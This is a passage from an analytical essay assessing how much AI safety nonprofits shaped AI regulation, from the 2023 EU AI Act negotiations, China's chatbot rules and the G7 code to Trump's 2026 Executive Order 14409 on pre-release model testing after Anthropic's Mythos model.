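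These appeals do not seem to have persuaded the French and German governments. Bertuzzi told Hendrix that in the week of the deal, ministers from both countries were still saying the text was not ready and asking negotiators not to rush. Before their ambassadors approved the Act on 2 February 2024, some governments were still unhappy with the rules for models and discussed reopening the talks. They seem to have accepted the rules more because they had run out of time and allies than because they had changed their minds.

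General alarm about AI may have helped more than any appeal to these governments. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main author at the Commission, told the Neue Zürcher Zeitung in 2025 that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios". With elections approaching, everyone wanted to pass a law quickly. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which relays the interview, mentions the pause letter as part of that atmosphere. Erixon's *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?* emphasises the shock of ChatGPT itself more. Mazzini knew the process from inside, but he now doubts whether AI should be regulated at all, and blaming alarm is a way of criticising the law. Both writers who report his views also oppose the Act.

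The rules would very probably have survived without ControlAI. They would probably also have survived without any of the safety nonprofits' efforts that autumn, since Parliament, the Commission, other member states and many smaller firms wanted them. But in mid-November Zenner gave the Act no better than even odds, and with odds that close, a little extra pressure from almost anyone could have changed the outcome.

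Some of that pressure came from abroad. Benifei said in November that the EU was watching Biden's order and the Bletchley summit, and that Parliament wanted "to put our chip on the table". Any nonprofit that helped bring about those two events also gave the negotiators in Brussels another reason to reach a deal.

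## What advocates failed to win, and similar rules adopted elsewhere and later

No government paused the training of any AI model in 2023, although a pause was the safety nonprofits' best-known demand. The demands that governments refused help explain the ones they accepted. The table covers six demands that at least one safety nonprofit, in the narrow or broad sense, made that year.

| Demand | United States | Britain | EU | Who else supported it |
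|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause in training | No | No | No | None of the leading labs |
| Licences for the most capable models | No | No | No | OpenAI and Microsoft, but not Anthropic |
| Compulsory outside audits | No, developers report their own tests | No, a government institute runs voluntary tests | No, negotiators dropped them | OpenAI's chief executive, some EU negotiators |
| Liability for harm | No | No | Not in the AI Act, but a separate law extended product liability to software | The European Commission, which proposed that law in 2022 |
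| Reporting to government | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Voluntary only | Yes, including serious incidents at the top tier | Labs had promised to share information about risks |
| Public bodies able to test models | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Office | Labs had promised Britain early access |

Measured by preference attainment, the nonprofits got reporting and public testing bodies, two of the six policies they wanted, though Britain didn't make reporting or testing compulsory. The labs already supported both policies, but a lab's support wasn't always enough. Altman had asked Congress for licences and independent audits and got neither.

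The EU is the main place where nonprofits won something the labs opposed. The AI Act imposed binding duties even though Google opposed a separate tier for the most powerful models and OpenAI resisted turning its own safety measures into a legal minimum. Parliament, groups focused on AI's present harms, and many small firms also wanted those duties, so the safety nonprofits can't take sole credit.

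This pattern of wins and losses is good evidence that safety nonprofits could not override governments or companies, which weakens the strongest charges of capture, but it is poor evidence about whether they tipped close decisions. Nonprofits with no influence would have "won" exactly the demands that someone more powerful also wanted. Those with moderate influence would have had much the same record, because a little extra pressure succeeds only when a decision is already close.

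The labs' acceptance is also hard to treat as a separate cause, because OpenAI's willingness to test for self-replication came partly from the Alignment Research Center, which had run the first such test. Officials may also have influenced the nonprofits. Those with contacts in government may have asked for reporting rules because they had heard that officials would accept them.

Illinois has since adopted one of the refused demands. In 2026 it became the first American state to require third-party audits of AI systems, under a law that takes effect in January 2027, according to a news report republished by the advocacy group Encode. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so its passage doesn't show that nonprofits can win such a rule when the leading labs oppose it.

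### China's chatbot rules and the G7 code

China had binding rules for generative AI before the United States or the EU did, and safety nonprofits had very little to do with them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023. It and six other agencies issued the final rules in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August.

The measures require companies to uphold "core socialist values", use lawful training data and label AI-made images and video. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The draft had required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no chatbot could guarantee. The final version requires only effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempts systems that companies don't offer to the public. Chinese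 officials evidently listened to industry too, or at least worried about holding it back.

The main purpose was to control information. The agency already had rules for recommendation algorithms, and its rules on synthetic media are dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It then applied its existing methods to chatbots. The draft came out less than three weeks after the pause letter, but it did not address extinction or loss of control, so the letter is very unlikely to have prompted it.

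The Chinese case supports the view that popular chatbots and willing officials were enough to produce some regulation in 2023. China's measures have no compute threshold and no tests for self-replication, which fits the view that nonprofits and labs influenced the content of Western rules, though a government concerned mainly with censorship would probably have left those out whoever advised it. In practice, companies in China needed official clearance before opening a chatbot to the public. This was something like the licensing that Western governments refused, but it was required because of what the chatbot might say rather than because it might escape control.

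The G7 code looks much more like the American documents. Japan chaired the group in 2023, and its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, met Altman in Tokyo on 10 April. Digital ministers discussed generative AI at the end of that month, and in May the leaders began the Hiroshima AI process. They published a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI on 30 October, the day Biden signed his order. The process began ten days before the extinction statement appeared, so the statement can't have prompted it. Japan needed an agenda for its summit and AI was being widely discussed, which seems enough to explain it.

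The G7 code's eleven actions include testing models before release, protecting model weights, reporting publicly on models' abilities and marking AI-made content, all of which were in the July White House commitments. Under the code, developers should also consider the risk of models copying themselves, a clause that appears in nearly the same words in the commitments. American diplomats very probably brought that wording to the negotiations. If so, the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, deserves some credit for the clause, because the idea began there and reached the code through OpenAI and the White House.

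The G7's code isn't an independent test of what governments would have done without the nonprofits, because the G7 includes the United States, Britain and the three largest EU countries, whose officials were working on the other 2023 policies at the same time. The code also didn't always help those who wanted strict rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy based their alternative to binding EU rules on the G7's principles.

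### The repeal of Biden's order

Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office, as he had promised during his campaign, through an order that revoked many of Biden's policies. Three days later, another order required officials to review what agencies had done under the repealed one. The Commerce Department had proposed permanent reporting rules for AI developers in September 2024 but never finished them. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

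The order's binding rules for developers were gone, and Trump seemed unlikely to want anything similar. But the institute for testing models survived under a new name, so Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) goes a little too far when it describes the Trump administration as having dismantled every meaningful safety effort of the Biden years.

He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, creating a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models before companies release them. The order is the closest thing to a repeat of the American case, but under a president who disliked regulation and whose advisers used "doomer" as an insult.

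### Mythos and the officials it alarmed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave only selected partners access. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial companies, according to the Washington think tank CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities, so officials could not treat the danger as one company's problem.

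Nearly every account attributes the order to Mythos. The evidence for this is stronger than for most explanations of the 2023 policies, because the administration's critics and supporters agree on it and the timing fits. Officials went from no plan to a signed order in about two months.

Bessent then did much of the advocacy inside the government. Axios reported in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, did not usually deal with AI policy but took seriously Bessent's warning about what Mythos could do to banks. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that he also thought a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly. None of these accounts traces his concern to a safety nonprofit.

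For a few weeks, it seemed the government might go much further. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said AI models might have to be proved safe before release, like drugs. Wiles publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

### Who changed the draft

Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony when some of the executives he had invited were already travelling to Washington. Under the draft order, companies could have given the government their models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

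David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had called the president that morning. An official quoted by Lawfare said Sacks called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Sacks feared that voluntary reviews would become licences in practice and that a later president could make them compulsory. Newspapers also reported calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but Musk said he spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg (The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). Trump already disliked regulation, so he didn't need much persuading.

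Twelve days later he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, with reviving it. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had also told the administration that it could not put off an order forever.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source saying that Sacks secured the shorter period, the voluntary form and a limit to advanced models. Sacks and another official also pushed for a clause ruling out compulsory licences. He probably deserves credit for the shorter period but less for the voluntary form, because CSIS compared the order with a leaked copy of the May draft and found that the draft was already voluntary and that the length of the review was the one notable change. Outsiders can rarely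 compare a text before and after lobbying in this way. Sacks, who had direct access to the president and was helped by his dislike of regulation, delayed the order by twelve days and cut 60 days from the review, but did not stop the order.

### What the nonprofits asked for in 2026

On 11 May, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, wrote to Trump about the planned order. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) begins by commending the administration's "reported intent" to screen models, so the letter cannot have given officials the idea. But its requests are detailed, which makes it a good test of whether the group influenced the order's content.

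The group wanted the review to cover chemical, biological and nuclear dangers as well as hacking, and suggested adding deception and self-replication. It proposed choosing companies by how much they spent on training or earned from AI, with thresholds of $100 million and $500 million a year. It asked for compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used, and for an incident reporting system. It also wanted the testing body from the Biden years, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to at least advise on the tests. The order adopted none of these requests. The group applauded it anyway, so an advocate's approval of a policy is weak evidence that the advocate got what it asked for.

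A week after that letter, more than 60 of Trump's political allies asked him to make testing and government approval compulsory. Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter, and Steve Bannon signed it. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also signed, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The institute, which had relied on the names of famous scientists in 2023, was now joining Trump loyalists. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which published the letter, noted that even officials who supported testing had already backed away from requiring approval.

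The day after Trump cancelled the signing, the institute also released a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The poll may have made reviving the order look safer, though no account of the revival mentions it. When Trump signed the order, the institute called it a step in the right direction but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026)).

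One person familiar with the May cancellation told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted". The remark is weak evidence of the nonprofits' influence, because calling a policy a doomers' project was a good way to discredit it with Trump. The final order was closer to the advice of Helen Toner, interim director of CSET, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded. In May she argued against giving regulators a veto over releases and said that the government's cybersecurity agency should have had early access to Mythos. Her advice was hardly unusual, since a critic of regulation at the Abundance Institute also liked voluntary testing.

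### The two orders compared

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) is three pages long. The Congressional Research Service divides it into nine tasks, while Stanford researchers counted 150 requirements in Biden's order.

| Subject | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | None; companies may take part |
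| Which models | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, until Commerce set its own criteria | Those that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Who examines them | Developers test their own models and report the results | Government examines them for up to 30 days before other partners get access |
| Dangers | Weapons, hacking and loss of control, with other sections on bias, jobs and privacy | Hacking |
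| Main agencies | Commerce, including NIST | Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency; NIST is consulted |
| Licences | Not created | Expressly not authorised |

The 2026 order is much narrower than Biden's and puts no legal duty on developers. It goes further in one respect, because it lets officials examine the model itself and not just the developer's report. That is closer to what RAND's Jeff Alstott recommended to senators in 2023 than anything Biden signed, though the order doesn't require independent assessors or give officials the power to block a model's release.

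The threshold also differs, because the National Security Agency will measure what a model can do instead of how much computation went into training it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls this a sturdier basis for reviewing models than the one in Biden's order, and rejects the idea that Trump was quietly borrowing from Biden. But the trade publication PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* says the new system closely mirrors the old requirement. The table gives more support to the NYU view, since the two orders share an aim but hardly any mechanisms.

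### Would capable models have brought such rules anyway?

The history of the 2026 order is strong evidence that a dangerous enough model will lead to government testing regardless of who is lobbying. Trump had repealed the earlier rules, his former AI adviser opposed new ones, and the nonprofits had far less access to his White House than they'd had to Biden's. If that administration turned to testing within two months of Mythos, most others probably would too. The officials who pushed hardest were worried about banks and government computers, which had been their responsibility since long before the first open letters about AI.

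The administration's next actions strengthen this argument. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models, which led to the models' withdrawal from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a wider release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the "voluntary" process had become licensing in practice. The think tank regularly criticizes Trump, but these events support its claim fairly well. Using existing powers and without relying on a nonprofit's draft, officials had come close to the licensing that safety nonprofits failed to win in 2023.

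The other reading is that the ideas and institutions left from the work of 2023 made the 2026 order easier to write. By the time Trump signed it, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to let CAISI test their models before release. CSIS therefore calls the order largely an expansion of existing practice to more agencies. Companies that had already submitted models for testing had less reason to fear a similar request, and officials could see that testing had not stopped anyone from releasing products. Without those years of testing, the government might have started with something cruder, such as the export controls it used ten days after the order.

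The main evidence against this reading is how the administration treated CAISI. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and while officials were working on the text, the White House even told it to take down an announcement of new testing agreements, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The administration gave the work to agencies with more experience of secrets and cyberattacks, and gave NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role. An administration reusing Biden's institutions would probably have given CAISI a leading part.

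The first reading better explains why there was an order at all. The second may explain part of its form and why the largest companies accepted it so readily. Even then, the safety nonprofits can claim only a share of the credit, and only if RAND or others influenced the testing clauses of Biden's order, those clauses led to the institute, and the institute's agreements made a difference in 2026. If each of these three conditions independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight.

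Mythos produced the order of 2026, but that does not mean ChatGPT would have produced the 2023 safety rules by itself. Mythos could already break into computers, and bank executives and officials could understand the threat at once. No model in 2023 could do anything comparable, and GPT-4 had failed its test for self-replication. The 2023 rules for advanced models were mostly precautions against abilities that did not yet exist. Somebody has to persuade governments that such precautions are worth taking, so the nonprofits may matter more in these cases than when everyone can see the danger.

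The 2026 case doesn't show what happens without safety nonprofits, either. They had less access to the president than before but more money and more political allies. The lab that developed Mythos also had long-standing ties to them, and it chose to withhold the model and announce how dangerous it was. Another developer might have released such a model with less warning, and the first alarm would then probably have come from an attack.

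The administration finished the testing framework in August but has kept it secret. It later refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Until the administration publishes the framework, outsiders can't check whether its tests copy CAISI's methods or are new.
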